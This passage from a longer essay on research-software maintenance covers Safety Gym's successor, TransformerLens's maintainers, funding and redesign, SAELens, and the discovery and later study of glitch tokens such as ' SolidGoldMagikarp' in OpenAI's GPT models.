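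The scoring also has a different baseline. OpenAI recommended normalised scores, which compare an agent with an unconstrained one that ignores costs, and supplied reference figures from its own training runs. Ji and colleagues normalised against their own new runs. On the first constrained level of the Point robot's goal task, their unconstrained agent earned a reward of 26.32 and a Lagrangian agent earned 12.46, a normalised score of 0.47. The same score in a paper from 2020 would be relative to a different baseline reward, earned by a slightly different robot.

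Comparisons within an old paper are still good evidence, since every method ran on the same version. But a later researcher can't copy the old results into a new table. They have to rerun the old method on the new tasks, which is easy if the published code still works. If that code needs mujoco-py, somebody has to port it first, and a method that nobody ports will tend to drop out of later comparisons whether or not it was any good.

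This is easy to overlook because researchers often describe the two versions as one continuous project. According to *SB-TRPO*, Safety-Gymnasium originally came from OpenAI, and Ji's group has since "maintained and extended" it. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) more accurately calls it "a modern successor".

A rewrite can also retest an earlier conclusion. In 2019 OpenAI reported that Lagrangian methods surprisingly outperformed Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), a more elaborate technique introduced by Achiam and others two years before. This overturned an earlier result. Ji and colleagues later compared OpenAI's algorithm code with their own on ten tasks, dividing average reward by average cost. With OpenAI's code, the two Lagrangian methods scored 0.40 and 0.41 and CPO scored 0.27, the same order as in 2019. With the Peking group's code, CPO scored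 0.56, between the Lagrangian methods at 0.51 and 0.64.

OpenAI's finding may therefore have been partly due to how its staff programmed CPO. The ratio is a crude measure, because it favours agents whose cost is far below the limit, and six of the ten tasks were Velocity tasks that Safety Gym never had. Even so, the choice of codebase roughly doubled CPO's score, a larger difference than the gap between CPO and the Lagrangian methods in either codebase.

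Tomilin and colleagues, at Eindhoven University of Technology, faced the problem again in 2026 when they rebuilt many of the same tasks to run on graphics processors. They made the navigation tasks harder and told readers not to compare the scores with published Safety-Gymnasium results. For one task that they could match closely, in which a four-legged "Ant" runs under a speed limit, they trained agents on both versions ten times. Both sets of agents reached a reward of about 3,000 with a cost close to 25, though those on the new version took roughly half as many training steps. This is good evidence that the new version behaves like the old one where the task is the same, though it doesn't make the other scores comparable. A similar test of Safety Gym against Safety-Gymnasium would have been most useful in 2023, when more people still had Safety Gym working.

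### How active Safety-Gymnasium is now

In 2023, PyPI's *Safety-Gymnasium* page accurately described the library as under heavy development. Safety CLI's *Safety-gymnasium* lists version 1.2.1, from 24 August 2023, as the newest release. RepositoryStats' *PKU-Alignment / safety-gymnasium* counted 70 code changes by February 2025, 65 of them from roughly the first year. One contributor made more than half of those 65, so the project's truck factor may be as low as one.

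The maintainers made another change at the end of February 2025, and GitHub listed the latest update as 4 December 2025. But Ecosyste.ms shows only two contributions merged into *safety-gymnasium*, and nine new issues, over a year that ended around September 2025. As of July 2026, the PKU-Alignment page still featured the library and the group had not archived it.

The group's interests have shifted, which probably explains much of the slowdown. Its page now gives its focus as aligning large language models, and its most popular project there, Safe RLHF, applies constrained reinforcement learning to human judgements of a model's answers. In its launch post for Safety Gym, OpenAI had named combining constraints with human preferences as one of three directions it most wanted to pursue. Work on the idea behind Safety Gym is therefore more active than work on either version of the software.

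People still use the rebuild. As of mid-June 2026, pepy.tech counted 2,746 downloads of *safety-gymnasium* in 30 days, including automated ones, and version 1.0.0 rather than the latest had the largest share over the previous quarter. *DSRL*, another team's collection of recorded robot behaviour on GitHub, also draws on it. *HASARD* (2025), an earlier benchmark from Tomilin's team, calls Safety-Gymnasium the most comprehensive related work but objects that its six Velocity tasks are effectively one task with different robots.

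Code rot is the more urgent problem. Safety-Gymnasium requires exact versions of MuJoCo and of pygame, a graphics library. According to its instructions, it doesn't support Python 3.11, released in 2022, because of pygame. For now, a new user can get around this by installing an older Python. The library isn't orphaned yet, since somebody was still changing it a year ago, but it is closer to being orphaned than one would guess from its download figures.

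### A rescue, or three years of duplicated work?

Not all of the delay of just over three years between OpenAI's release and the Peking group's first code was wasted. mujoco-py still had support for the first two years, so Safety Gym depended on an abandoned physics interface for closer to one year. A handover would not have avoided the main technical job, because a new maintainer inside or outside OpenAI would also have had to replace mujoco-py and adopt Gymnasium. The Peking group's new robots, tasks and algorithms did not duplicate earlier work.

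Some work was duplicated. Tomilin and colleagues list Bullet-Safety-Gym, from 2022, as another benchmark for safe navigation, built on a different physics engine. Its developers might have contributed to Safety Gym instead if someone had been there to accept their work, though they may have preferred a different engine anyway. Researchers also rebuild software that still works. The Eindhoven team did so because they wanted training up to 200 times faster, which is a good reason to start again even if the original is maintained.

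The rescue reading is therefore the stronger one. There was continuing demand for a shared test, the licence permitted reuse, and a funded team had the right skills. A handover could mainly have saved the link between old and new results. OpenAI's staff could have rerun their reference agents on both versions and published the differences, which would probably have taken weeks. Like OpenAI around 2021, the Peking group has now turned its attention elsewhere while its software is still usable. It could still run those comparisons for a successor, and the Eindhoven team has already done one.

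## TransformerLens: one maintainer at a time on short grants

Nobody from the original teams maintains Lucid or Safety Gym any more. A new maintainer has taken over TransformerLens, the last of the three software cases, each time an old one stepped back. Four years after its first release, researchers still use it heavily to study the insides of language models. But it has had only one primary maintainer at a time, and for part of that period the maintainer depended on short grants.

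### Reading, storing and changing activations

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or word fragments, and represents each one as a long list of numbers. A series of layers adds to these lists, and the model predicts the next token from the final version. Software for ordinary use returns the prediction and discards the intermediate numbers. TransformerLens gives access to them through hooks, which are fixed points in the calculation where researchers can attach a function. The function receives the numbers at that point and can save or replace them before the model continues.

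GPT-2 Small is an OpenAI model from 2019 with 12 layers and 768 numbers per token. Suppose it completes "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in the city of" with "Rome", and a researcher wants to know how many layers it needs to work out the city. They run the first sentence with the command `run_with_cache`, which returns the prediction and a store of the activations. The entry `blocks.6.hook_resid_pre` holds the 768 numbers for each token as they enter the seventh layer (numbering starts at 0).

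The researcher then runs the Colosseum sentence with a hook at the same point. The hook replaces the numbers for the final "of" with the stored ones from the Eiffel Tower sentence. If the model now answers "Paris", those numbers already contained the city by the seventh layer. If it still answers "Rome", later layers probably fetch the city from the word "Colosseum" earlier in the sentence. Repeating the swap at every layer shows roughly where the answer changes. This technique, called activation patching, takes a few lines of code with the library. Newcomers can start with the simpler *Transformer Lens Main Demo Notebook*, which stores the activations for one sentence and charts how much each token draws on the others in the first layer.

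### Nanda, Meyer and Larson

Neel Nanda wrote TransformerLens in 2022, after leaving Anthropic's interpretability team to do independent research. In a note on the project page, he recalls getting extremely frustrated with the open tools, which included good ones for using and training models but very few for taking them apart. TransformerLens began partly as a substitute for Garcon, a tool for this purpose that Nelson Elhage and Chris Olah had built at Anthropic and that only the company's staff could use. Garcon's interface heavily influenced Nanda's design.

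Nanda later moved on to other work. Joseph Bloom, another interpretability researcher and the second author in the library's recommended citation, found the next maintainer. At the end of March 2024, he asked Bryce Meyer, a software engineer with almost 15 years of experience, whether he might take the job. Meyer had become more involved in AI safety only in the previous nine months. He began part-time within days, as he explained that spring in *TransformerLens 2.0*.

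In his first month, Meyer and the library's volunteers cleared the backlog of pull requests (changes that people offer to a project) he had inherited, many of which had been waiting for quite some time. They merged about 30, from around 20 people, but the list of reported faults and requests was still full. Meyer also split up a file of nearly 3,000 lines that held 18 components in no useful order. The library evidently had plenty of willing contributors before he arrived, but too little time was available to review their changes.

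The next handover was slower and probably better. Jonah Larson, also a software engineer, had worked with Meyer on several complex projects in an earlier job. He followed Meyer's work on the next version from summer 2025, began contributing that autumn, and became primary maintainer in February 2026. In *TransformerLens 3.0*, Larson (2026) wrote that Meyer needed to step back, but gave no reason. He also called Meyer an invaluable resource while he was finishing the release. By June, the top of the project page listed both men as maintainers, although the credits further down still listed only Meyer.

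Both successors were found by chance through personal contacts. Bloom was chatting with Meyer, and Meyer knew a former colleague who was interested. No organisation was responsible for making sure a successor was found. If Meyer had stepped back in spring 2025, before Larson began following the project, it might have taken much longer to find somebody who understood the library's half-finished redesign.

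### How many projects depend on it

In July 2025 Sheikh Abdur Raheem Ali, writing in support of a funding request on Manifund, said that over 500 public code repositories relied on TransformerLens. They included some from Meta's research arm and from several AI safety organisations, among them Redwood Research, Apollo Research and METR, which tests what AI models can do. The count leaves out private code and probably includes many finished projects and student exercises that nobody runs any more, so it is better evidence of how widely the library has spread than of how many people currently use it.

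The published research is easier to judge. In TransformerLens's gallery of work involving the library, one paper studies how a small network that has memorised its training examples later learns the general rule. Another automates the search for circuits. A third finds that a model trained only on Othello moves keeps an internal record of the board. These results are well known, and several of their authors worked outside the big companies at the time.

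The library also matters for training new researchers. Callum McDougall used TransformerLens to write the interpretability exercises for ARENA, a training course in AI safety engineering, and called it invaluable in creating the course. A serious fault in the library would therefore affect people who have never used anything else and are least able to work around it.

### What the maintainer lived on

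The Long-Term Future Fund reportedly gave Meyer a $50,000 stipend for six months, dated April 2023, and a $90,000 stipend for a year, dated April 2024. In July 2025, Meyer applied on Manifund for $10,000 for two months of his time and $3,000 for Fabian, a contributor he was mentoring. With the full goal of $30,000, Meyer could have managed the library for the rest of 2025. Nanda, who had suggested that Meyer apply, paid for the two months. Nanda disclosed that he had created the library and that some of his own projects would benefit, though not financially.

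| Award or request | Date given | Would last until about | Per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50,000 for six months | April 2023 | October 2023 | $8,333 |
| $90,000 for a year | April 2024 | April 2025 | $7,500 |
| $10,000 for two months | July 2025 | September 2025 | $5,000 |
| Full Manifund goal, less Fabian's $3,000 | July 2025 | December 2025 | $4,500 |

On these dates, Meyer had no grant from October 2023 to April 2024, or from April to July 2025. Both gaps are doubtful.

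The first gap can't have been in paid maintenance, because Meyer didn't become maintainer until April 2024. An award to him in April 2023 would also have come before the nine months in which he says he became more involved in AI safety. The report *April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) lists the fund's grants from January 2022 to the end of April 2023, and Meyer's name isn't among them. He could have been one of the recipients who asked for anonymity or for no public report. But the list includes a six-month stipend of exactly $50,000, which the fund awarded to Joseph Bloom in February 2023 for research on a different kind of model. Either Meyer's first stipend has the wrong date, or it paid for something other than TransformerLens.

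The April dates may come from the headings of the fund's reports. The report by Bergal and colleagues lists a payout date of 1 April 2023 but covers sixteen months of decisions. The next report, *May 2023 to March 2024* (Zhang, Parikh and colleagues, 2024), lists a payout date of 1 April 2024 and covers eleven months. A date copied from either heading could be wrong by most of a year or more.

If instead both stipends paid for TransformerLens and ran one after the other from April 2024, the money would have lasted eighteen months, until about October 2025. The Manifund request would have come three months before the money ran out, and there would have been no gap in 2025.

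Even a correct award date doesn't show when the money arrived. Bergal and colleagues listed a $220,000 stipend for the researcher Alexander Turner with a decision date of April 2023. The fund still hadn't paid it when they wrote their report, which gives the fund's reserves as of 3 July. The fund had also put on hold roughly the bottom 40% of the grants that met its standard, because it was unsure how much money it would have. A grantee can therefore have an approved project but no income. The sums and dates of Meyer's two stipends should count as provisional until somebody checks them against the fund's record in EA Funds' *Grants Database*, which covers 1,591 grants made between 2017 and 2025.

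More is known about the period from July 2025. In a later update on the Manifund page, Meyer reported that he had released a first test version of TransformerLens 3 and had funding for full-time development until the end of the year, most likely 2025. He didn't name the donor. Larson took over as primary maintainer in February 2026, so the project may have gone a month or more without a grant or a new primary maintainer. However, Larson was already contributing by then, and Meyer may have kept working.

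If these figures are right and the Manifund request reached its goal, the three awards total $170,000. That is about $340 for each of the 500 repositories that relied on the library, which seems very cheap.

### Selling upkeep as a new feature

The Manifund request was mainly for a new component, TransformerBridge, that would make it much easier to add models. The request listed ordinary support for the existing library near the end, as the use for any additional funds. This was sensible, since donors could see what they would get in two months. But people were answering questions and fixing bugs all the time, and that work was easiest to fund with whatever money was left over.

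Grants from the Long-Term Future Fund had also become harder to get. Excluding applications it rejected at first glance, the fund accepted 50% in the sixteen months to April 2023 and 23.7% in the following eleven. It raised its standard for mechanistic interpretability grants in particular, because the field now attracted more money and jobs elsewhere. Zhang and colleagues called this a mild to moderate change. The argument is reasonable for research but weaker for shared tools, because a company can hire interpretability researchers without funding the library that outsiders use.

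The fund's managers disagreed about another of its grants, which gave $99,330 to Alignment Ecosystem Development, a non-profit that builds and maintains about 15 websites and similar projects for people in AI safety. The manager who led the assessment strongly supported the grant, while two others who looked closely doubted that it met the fund's standard. Oliver Habryka, one of the managers, was not especially enthusiastic about any single project. He supported the grant mainly because he had heard of many people benefiting in various ways, and he thought that good infrastructure often helps in ways that are diffuse and hard to see. The grant passed in a vote. The case for TransformerLens was easier to make because anybody could count its hundreds of dependent projects, but its benefits were similarly spread out.

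### Why new models took so long to arrive

Much of the maintainer's time went on work created by an early design decision. Versions 1 and 2 of TransformerLens ran models through one general implementation of a transformer, the design behind almost all current language models, instead of running each model's original code. Somebody had to fit each new kind of model into this implementation. The great advantage was that code written to study GPT-2 would also work on a Llama model from Meta, often with only the model's name changed.

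The drawback was that models differ in many small ways, such as how they encode the position of each token or where they normalise their activations. For each new architecture, a contributor had to reproduce these details, convert the published weights to match, and show that the result gave the same output as the original on Hugging Face, the site where most developers publish open models. Meyer found in 2024 that many people didn't know how to begin, and that lack of support for particular models was among users' most common complaints.

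The copies weren't always accurate either. In the notes for version 2.2.0, reproduced by Safety CLI, the maintainers reported greatly improved accuracy across all models and urged everybody to update. Version 2.9.0 again brought a number of models closer to the originals, according to TransformerLens' *Releases*. One fix was for the BLOOM models, which had produced strange output when users turned on a common setting that avoids repeating calculations. These faults resemble the one Gorton found in Lucent, but TransformerLens' maintainers kept looking for them and publishing corrections.

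The same notes describe a more routine repair in version 2.9.1, which added one package to the list of requirements after an outside dependency changed. This kind of problem can permanently disable an unmaintained library, but with a maintainer in place, fixing it took one minor release.

In spring 2024 Meyer described three possible solutions to the larger problem. The library could wrap the Hugging Face version of a model, let outsiders publish support for new models as plug-ins, or keep its own implementations but share more code among them. He thought it very likely that none of these would be the final solution. But by July 2025 he had a working prototype of the Hugging Face wrapper, and version 3.0 is built around it.

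TransformerBridge leaves the original model code in place. For each architecture, a short piece of code called an adapter records which part is the attention mechanism, which is the normalisation and so on, and attaches hooks with standard names. Researchers use the same commands as before, and contributors no longer have to rewrite the model. Version 3.0, which Larson released on 17 April 2026, had adapters for 48 architectures, compared with roughly two dozen model families at the time of version 2.0.

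Larson also said that 9,000 models are supported. That figure mostly reflects how many published models share an architecture, and the project separately lists the ones somebody has checked from end to end. The redesign has also moved some of the maintenance burden. Each adapter relies on the internal layout of Hugging Face's code, so a reorganisation there could break the adapter even if the model hasn't changed.

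The new version took a long time. Meyer had hoped in 2024 to settle the problem within a year. The plan in the Manifund request was to reach a test version after two months of work, and the finished release came nine months after the request. Part of the delay was deliberate, because Meyer kept version 3 in testing until it could do everything that version 2 did. He had also hoped to work on the library full-time for at least a year from spring 2024. Steadier funding might have made the release earlier, but nothing he or Larson wrote shows by how much.

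### Rerunning an older paper

The redesign creates a less obvious problem for anyone checking a published result. The old loader, `HookedTransformer.from_pretrained`, adjusted a model's weights by default to make them easier to interpret. The new one leaves the weights unchanged. The adjustments don't affect which token the model predicts, but they change the internal values that researchers measure.

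The most important adjustment concerns normalisation. Let x be the list of numbers for one token. GPT-2 first subtracts the list's average and divides by its standard deviation, giving x̂. It then multiplies each number by a learned scale γ and adds a learned offset β. The next component multiplies the result by a matrix W and adds b. Writing ⊙ for multiplication entry by entry, and diag(γ) for the matrix with γ along its diagonal, the calculation is

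W(γ ⊙ x̂ + β) + b = (W diag(γ)) x̂ + (Wβ + b).

The old loader stored W diag(γ) as the new matrix and Wβ + b as the new offset, and dropped γ and β. The component's output stays the same, but a researcher who reads the activation just before the matrix gets x̂ instead of the original model's γ ⊙ x̂ + β.

The loader also subtracted the average from what each component added to x. GPT-2 removes that average at the next normalisation anyway, so this too changed the stored activations but not the predictions.

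Another adjustment shifted the model's final scores by subtracting their average. If the raw scores for three possible next tokens are 5, 3 and 1, they become 2, 0 and −2. The gap between the first two is still 2. The first token's probability also stays at about 87%, because the model computes probabilities by taking the exponential of each score and dividing by the total, which cancels any constant shift. Probabilities and score gaps reported in a paper should therefore be the same under both loaders, but raw scores and activation sizes may differ.

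TransformerLens's migration guide describes the changed default as the biggest difference in behaviour between the old and new loaders. Calling `enable_compatibility_mode()` in the new loader restores the old behaviour. If somebody converts an old notebook and forgets that call, the notebook may still run to the end but produce a chart that doesn't match the paper, and they could easily conclude that the original finding was wrong.

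Old code can keep using the old loader in version 3, and the guide sets no firm deadline for switching. Larson intends to remove the loader in the next major version, though he says the decision is not yet official. He may remove the old hook names at the same time. The one in the example above, `blocks.6.hook_resid_pre`, is already an alias for the new name `blocks.6.hook_in`.

Someone who wants to rerun a paper from 2023 should probably start by installing the exact version of TransformerLens used in the paper. Knowing that it was "version 1" isn't enough, because Meyer found that earlier maintainers had renamed and removed things between 1.0 and 1.17, and he didn't think it worth working out the full extent. If the old version reproduces the published numbers, the researcher can repeat the test with the new loader in compatibility mode, which applies the same adjustments to the original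 model code. A result that appears only in the first run may have come from an error in the library's old copy of the model. This comparison is much easier while both loaders still work, and it would be worth making for the field's most cited results before the old one is removed.

Large models are an exception because the old loader could split them across several graphics cards, and the new one had no equivalent setting when it was released. Larson was still working out how to provide one.

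### Letting Claude draft the adapters

Even with the new design, somebody has to write an adapter for each new architecture. When Larson released version 3.0, he was building a tool that would take Hugging Face's name for an architecture and have Claude, Anthropic's AI model, draft an adapter for a contributor to finish. He hopes to eventually automate the job completely.

Writing an adapter suits a language model quite well, because it has dozens of existing adapters to imitate and can check its work against the original model. Anyone who submits an adapter must run it through a verification suite that compares its outputs with those of the Hugging Face version, so a draft that gets the outputs wrong should fail before a person spends much time on it.

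Matching outputs are weaker evidence that the hooks are correct. An adapter could attach the label for one internal quantity to a neighbouring one without changing the model's output. That would be a serious fault in an interpretability library, because researchers rely on the labels. According to the project page, the main test benchmark also assumes a transformer's layout, so it doesn't cover Mamba models, which process text differently. The maintainers test those separately, with 81 tests.

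The tool should therefore save more time in writing adapters than in reviewing them. If drafts become very easy to produce, Larson could end up with more to review than before, much as Meyer inherited a queue of volunteers' contributions in 2024. The tool would still make the library less dependent on one person's knowledge, because a new maintainer who has never added a model could get a working example in an afternoon. Decisions such as when to remove the old loader would still need someone who knows how people use it.

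### Who might pay for it next

When Larson announced version 3.0, he didn't say whether anyone was paying him, and the June 2026 project page doesn't list a funder. By then the library was in good technical condition and supported more than 50 architecture families, but its last publicly announced funding was for 2025.

The Long-Term Future Fund, which reportedly funded Meyer's stipends, has since closed. EA Funds' *The Long-Term Future Fund has closed* directs applicants to a successor, the Transformative AI Fund, which began in August 2026 according to Giving What We Can's *Effective Altruism Funds*. In EA Funds' *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, the outgoing head explained that other funders had set up large programmes for similar work and that the managers had more valuable things to do. Some grants had also taken disproportionate legal effort, including grants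 to individuals, a category that covers a maintainer without an employer.

The new fund could easily afford a stipend like Meyer's, because its grants will typically be below $150,000. But EA Funds wants it to concentrate on early-stage projects, and expects most grants to achieve little or nothing and an occasional success to justify the rest. Maintenance is almost the opposite, with a small but nearly certain benefit. The fund does accept applications from individuals and from existing organisations with a new idea, so Larson's best option might be to apply for funding for a new feature, as Meyer did.

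Lightcone Commons, a platform Habryka recently started, may be a better prospect. It accepts applications from individuals at any time and plans a funding round about every three months, with $15 million to $25 million expected in the first. The Long-Term Future Fund's managers are sending it most of the roughly $2.8 million they have set aside for existing applicants and similar projects. A maintainer with a few months of funding left could apply to two or three rounds before running out, which would be very hard with an annual programme.

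### SAELens and the risk of relying on one method

SAELens is a related library for training and analysing sparse autoencoders, the kind of network Gorton used to find the missing curve detectors. Bloom first published it from his own account. In 2024 Meyer and his contributors added a feature for working with sparse autoencoders to TransformerLens, but removed it almost immediately and directed users to SAELens. That was a good decision for an overstretched maintainer because it left him less code to look after.

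The package page for an early release of SAELens named two maintainers, Bloom and David Chanin. The code has since moved to the account of Decode Research, an organisation that builds interpretability tools. The recommended citation now lists Bloom, Curt Tigges, Anthony Duong and Chanin as authors, but they don't necessarily all maintain the software. If a maintainer leaves, the organisation can give someone else access to the code. TransformerLens also has an organisational account on GitHub and now names two maintainers, so the difference between the libraries is smaller than it was in 2024.

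SAELens has also become less dependent on TransformerLens. According to the version 6 documentation, SAELens autoencoders work with any PyTorch model, including those loaded directly from Hugging Face. If TransformerLens stopped working, SAELens users would lose a convenient integration but could still do most of their research.

More maintainers can't protect against a loss of interest in sparse autoencoders. Google DeepMind's interpretability team titled one of its progress updates on the Alignment Forum *Negative Results for SAEs On Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research*. The return to single neurons in 2026 gave researchers another reason to do without autoencoders. If this trend continues, fewer people will train new ones, and volunteers will have less reason to work on a library for training them.

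TransformerLens is much less exposed to such changes, because a researcher who switches from autoencoders to neurons still needs to read and alter activations. Its users would be in more trouble if its maintainer left, since hundreds of projects would still rely on it. SAELens would probably be safer if any one person left. If its method goes out of use, its maintainers may do best to retire it with a final version that can still load published autoencoders.

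## Glitch tokens: a finding half taken up and half lost

Anyone with the right skills could repair Lucid, Safety Gym or TransformerLens because the code is public, but a finding about a company's private model is harder to follow up. In January 2023, two researchers on a mentorship programme discovered that some of OpenAI's language models could not repeat certain strings of text, such as " SolidGoldMagikarp", and gave bizarre replies instead. These strings are now called glitch tokens. Other researchers explained the basic fault and learned to detect it automatically. Nobody has explained some of the stranger behaviour, and a year after the discovery OpenAI withdrew the models that produced it.

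### How a clustering exercise turned up strange words

GPT-2 and GPT-3 share a list of 50,257 tokens, and a program called a tokeniser splits any text into items from that list. To build such a list, developers start with single characters, find the pair that most often occurs side by side in a large sample of text, and add that pair as a new token. They repeat this thousands of times. Common words end up as single tokens, often with the space before them included, and so do odd strings that are frequent enough in the sample, such as the username of somebody who posts constantly.

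A token's embedding is the list of numbers that represents it when it enters the model. In GPT-J, an open model that uses the same tokens as GPT-2, the list has 4,096 numbers. An embedding can be treated as a point in space, and tokens with related meanings tend to lie close together.

While developing a way to generate prompts automatically, Jessica Rumbelow asked Matthew Watkins, a colleague on the SERI MATS programme, to help sort token embeddings into clusters. They used k-means, a standard method that assigns each token to the nearest of several centres, moves each centre to the average position of its tokens, and repeats. To see what a cluster was about, they looked up the token nearest its centre. Rumbelow and Watkins (2023) reported in *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)* that the same few strings kept appearing, including " SolidGoldMagikarp", " TheNitromeFan" and "cloneembedreportprint",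 even though they rarely belonged to the cluster in question.

These tokens lie close to the average of all the embeddings, called the centroid. In GPT-J a typical token is about 1.00 from the centroid, while " SolidGoldMagikarp" is 0.063 from it. Geometry shows why such a token would come up so often. If every member of a cluster is at distance 1 from the centroid, and the cluster's own centre is at distance r, the average squared distance from a member to the cluster's centre is 1 − r², while a token at the centroid has a squared distance of r². When r² is less than one half, as it will be for a loose cluster, the token at the centroid is closer to the cluster's centre than a typical member is.

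The technical follow-up *SolidGoldMagikarp II* (Rumbelow and Watkins, 2023) found the strange tokens near the centroid in GPT-2 Small but unusually far from it in GPT-2 XL, a larger version of the same model.

### What the models did with them

A web search for the strings explained little, so Rumbelow and Watkins asked ChatGPT about them, which treated " SolidGoldMagikarp" as the word "distribute". They then asked davinci-instruct-beta, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions, to repeat each of the 50,257 tokens. A program checked the replies and ruled out all but a few thousand tokens. They gave the remaining tokens to ChatGPT in lists of 50, which narrowed them to 374.

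Of these, they classed 241 as "merely confused". Most were word fragments that people seldom see alone, such as "ignty", which ChatGPT completed as "sovereignty". The other 133 were "truly weird". When the prompt contained "StreamerBot", davinci-instruct-beta replied "You're a jerk." One of its replies to " guiActiveUn" was "You are a banana." When Watkins added the word "immediately" to a request about " petertodd", the model spelled out, letter by letter, "Nothing is fair in this world of madness!"

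The replies could change from one run to the next even at temperature 0, which should make a model always pick its most probable next token. Rumbelow and Watkins guessed that several tokens had almost equal scores, and that tiny rounding errors determined which one the model picked.

They also tested three open models with prompts that gave three examples of successful repetition before the test string. The table shows how often each model repeated the string correctly.

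| Model | 85 glitch tokens | 100 English words | 100 nonsense strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 21% | 82% | 89% |
| GPT-2 XL | 51% | 98% | 94% |
| GPT-J | 20% | 100% | 100% |

The results for nonsense strings are the most useful because they show that the problem is with the token rather than its odd spelling. A tokeniser breaks a made-up string into several familiar pieces, which the model can copy one at a time, but a glitch token reaches the model as a single unfamiliar piece. Anyone can still check this because all three models are open.

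### Why a token can go untrained

Rumbelow and Watkins suggested that OpenAI had built the token list from scraped web pages but trained the models on more carefully selected text. Several glitch tokens are the names of Reddit users who took part in a forum for counting upwards, one number per post. One of them, davidjl123, had 163,477 posts there, according to Willison's *Examples of weird GPT-4 behavior for the string " davidjl"*. Others appear to come from the code of shopping sites and from video game log files. Strings like these could be common in the text used to build the list and almost absent from the training text.

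One researcher supported this in the comments by counting 99 tokens that never occur in OpenWebText, a public recreation of GPT-2's training data. The merging procedure can also leave useless tokens behind. " TheNitrome" is probably on the list only because it was an intermediate step in forming " TheNitromeFan".

Training treats such a token in two ways. Its input embedding changes only when the token appears in the text, so it stays close to its random starting value. The model also has a second list of numbers for each token, uᵢ, which it uses to predict what comes next. It scores token i by multiplying uᵢ with its current internal state h, number by number, and adding up the results. It then turns all the scores into probabilities pᵢ. After each prediction, basic training changes uᵢ by

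η(yᵢ − pᵢ)h,

where η is the step size and yᵢ is 1 if token i really came next and 0 if it did not. For a token that never comes next, yᵢ is always 0, so every step moves uᵢ away from h until the probability is close to zero. The result is a model that can't read the token properly and has learned never to write it.

GPT-2 uses the same weights for its input and output embeddings, so an unused token's embedding still changes during training, but for reasons unrelated to the token's meaning. This may be part of why these tokens are arranged differently in GPT-2 and GPT-J, though it can't explain the difference between the two sizes of GPT-2.

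### From a curiosity to a routine check

Finding the first glitch tokens took luck and thousands of prompts. Land and Bartolo (2024) automated the search in *Fishing for Magikarp*. Both worked at Cohere, a language model developer, and neither had been involved in the original discovery.

Their method first examines the tokeniser itself, for example to find tokens that it can never produce from ordinary text. It then uses the model's weights to rank the remaining tokens by how untrained they look. For models with separate input embeddings, one indicator is the embedding's length, because training tends to leave unused embeddings short. Another uses the output lists. Every unused token gets nearly the same pushes during training, so their lists end up pointing in similar directions. Land and Bartolo took the average ū of some tokens known to be unused, removed a component that all tokens share,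 and gave each token the score

1 − cos(uᵢ, ū),

where cos is 1 for two lists that point the same way. A score near zero makes a token suspicious. In the last step, they prompted the model to repeat the most suspicious tokens and confirmed those to which it gave almost no probability.

*Fishing for Magikarp* reports results for 24 models. Between 5% and 50% of the candidates failed the repetition test, or 0.1–1% of a model's vocabulary. For a vocabulary the size of GPT-2's, that would be roughly 50 to 500 tokens. The test did not confirm " SolidGoldMagikarp" as a glitch token in GPT-2, which is not very surprising, because GPT-2 XL had repeated about half of the original glitch tokens.

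Developers can use the procedure to find and remove wasted vocabulary entries, or to block inputs that might make a product misbehave. It works much less well for outsiders studying a closed model, because calculating the indicators requires the weights. Outsiders have to guess likely tokens and test them by prompting.

Later models still have the fault. Willison described GPT-4 reading " davidjl" as "jndl", "jspb" or "JDL". In January 2025, a LessWrong user called henry published a study of anomalous tokens in DeepSeek-V3 and R1, two open-weight Chinese models. LessWrong's *Glitch Tokens* page also lists an attempt at a nearly complete catalogue from September 2024. This work extends the finding to new models without depending on either of its discoverers, which is a very successful handover for a two-month project on a training programme.

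### The behaviour around " petertodd"

Watkins was more interested in what the models wrote when they failed. In April 2023, he published hundreds of outputs from three versions of GPT-3 in *The ‘ petertodd’ phenomenon*. The token " petertodd" probably comes from a Bitcoin developer's username, and Watkins stressed that he was studying the token and not the man.

Davinci-instruct-beta associated the token " petertodd" with words such as "tyrant", "antagonist" and "nihilist", and wrote bleak poems about death and decay when prompted for a poem about it. The original davinci model, which was not trained to follow instructions, wrote cruel folk tales in which " petertodd" met various animals.

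A third version, text-davinci-003, usually wrote about something else. Watkins asked it 2,000 times for a poem about " petertodd", and only 12 of the poems mentioned the name. " Leilan" appeared in 1,042 of them and " Skydragon" in 485. Both are glitch tokens and names of characters in the Japanese mobile game Puzzle & Dragons. The poems were mostly cheerful and rather generic.

Watkins accepted that machine learning theory might explain why the token caused erratic behaviour, but argued that it could not explain why the token caused "*this kind* of erratic behaviour". Land and Bartolo's work doesn't answer that question, because their test measures only whether a model can repeat a token, not what it writes instead.

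### The models that OpenAI withdrew

OpenAI shut down all its GPT-3 models on 4 January 2024. Its email to customers, copied in the forum thread *Old models are already gone*, listed davinci and text-davinci-003 among others. A repost of OpenAI's notice also lists davinci-instruct-beta, the model that produced the insults and the spelled-out sentences.

Watkins spent the last weeks before the shutdown trying to finish his experiments. In *′ petertodd’’s last stand*, Watkins (2024) appealed to OpenAI to let researchers keep some kind of access. He conceded that newer models had entirely superseded GPT-3 for ordinary use, but it was still the only model suitable for studying some of what he had found. GPT-2 and GPT-J were too small to show it reliably, and OpenAI did not offer the base version of GPT-4.

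| Experiment | What it needs | Can outsiders run it now? |
|---|---|---|
| Testing whether a model can repeat glitch tokens | GPT-2 or GPT-J | Yes |
| Looking for glitch tokens in the weights | Any open model | Yes |
| Insults and spelled-out sentences | davinci-instruct-beta | No |
| Dark folk tales | davinci | No |
| Poems that change the subject | text-davinci-003 | No |
| Examining GPT-3's own embeddings | GPT-3's weights | No, and they never could |

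Some results had become hard to reproduce even before the shutdown. At the start of 2023, asking the model to repeat a particular string of question marks and hyphens produced the same obscene insult every time. By the end of the year, the insult appeared in about 3% of runs, and the model repeated the string correctly in the rest. The reply to the " petertodd" prompt had also changed, though the model's name had stayed the same. Watkins didn't know why. Further training or a change in how OpenAI ran the model might have altered the outputs.

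ChatGPT changed more abruptly and stopped glitching on the known tokens on about 14 February 2023. Watkins at first assumed that OpenAI had patched it in response to the discovery, but later thought it more likely that OpenAI had switched it to a new list of about 100,000 tokens. If so, the best-known symptom disappeared as a side effect of an unrelated upgrade.

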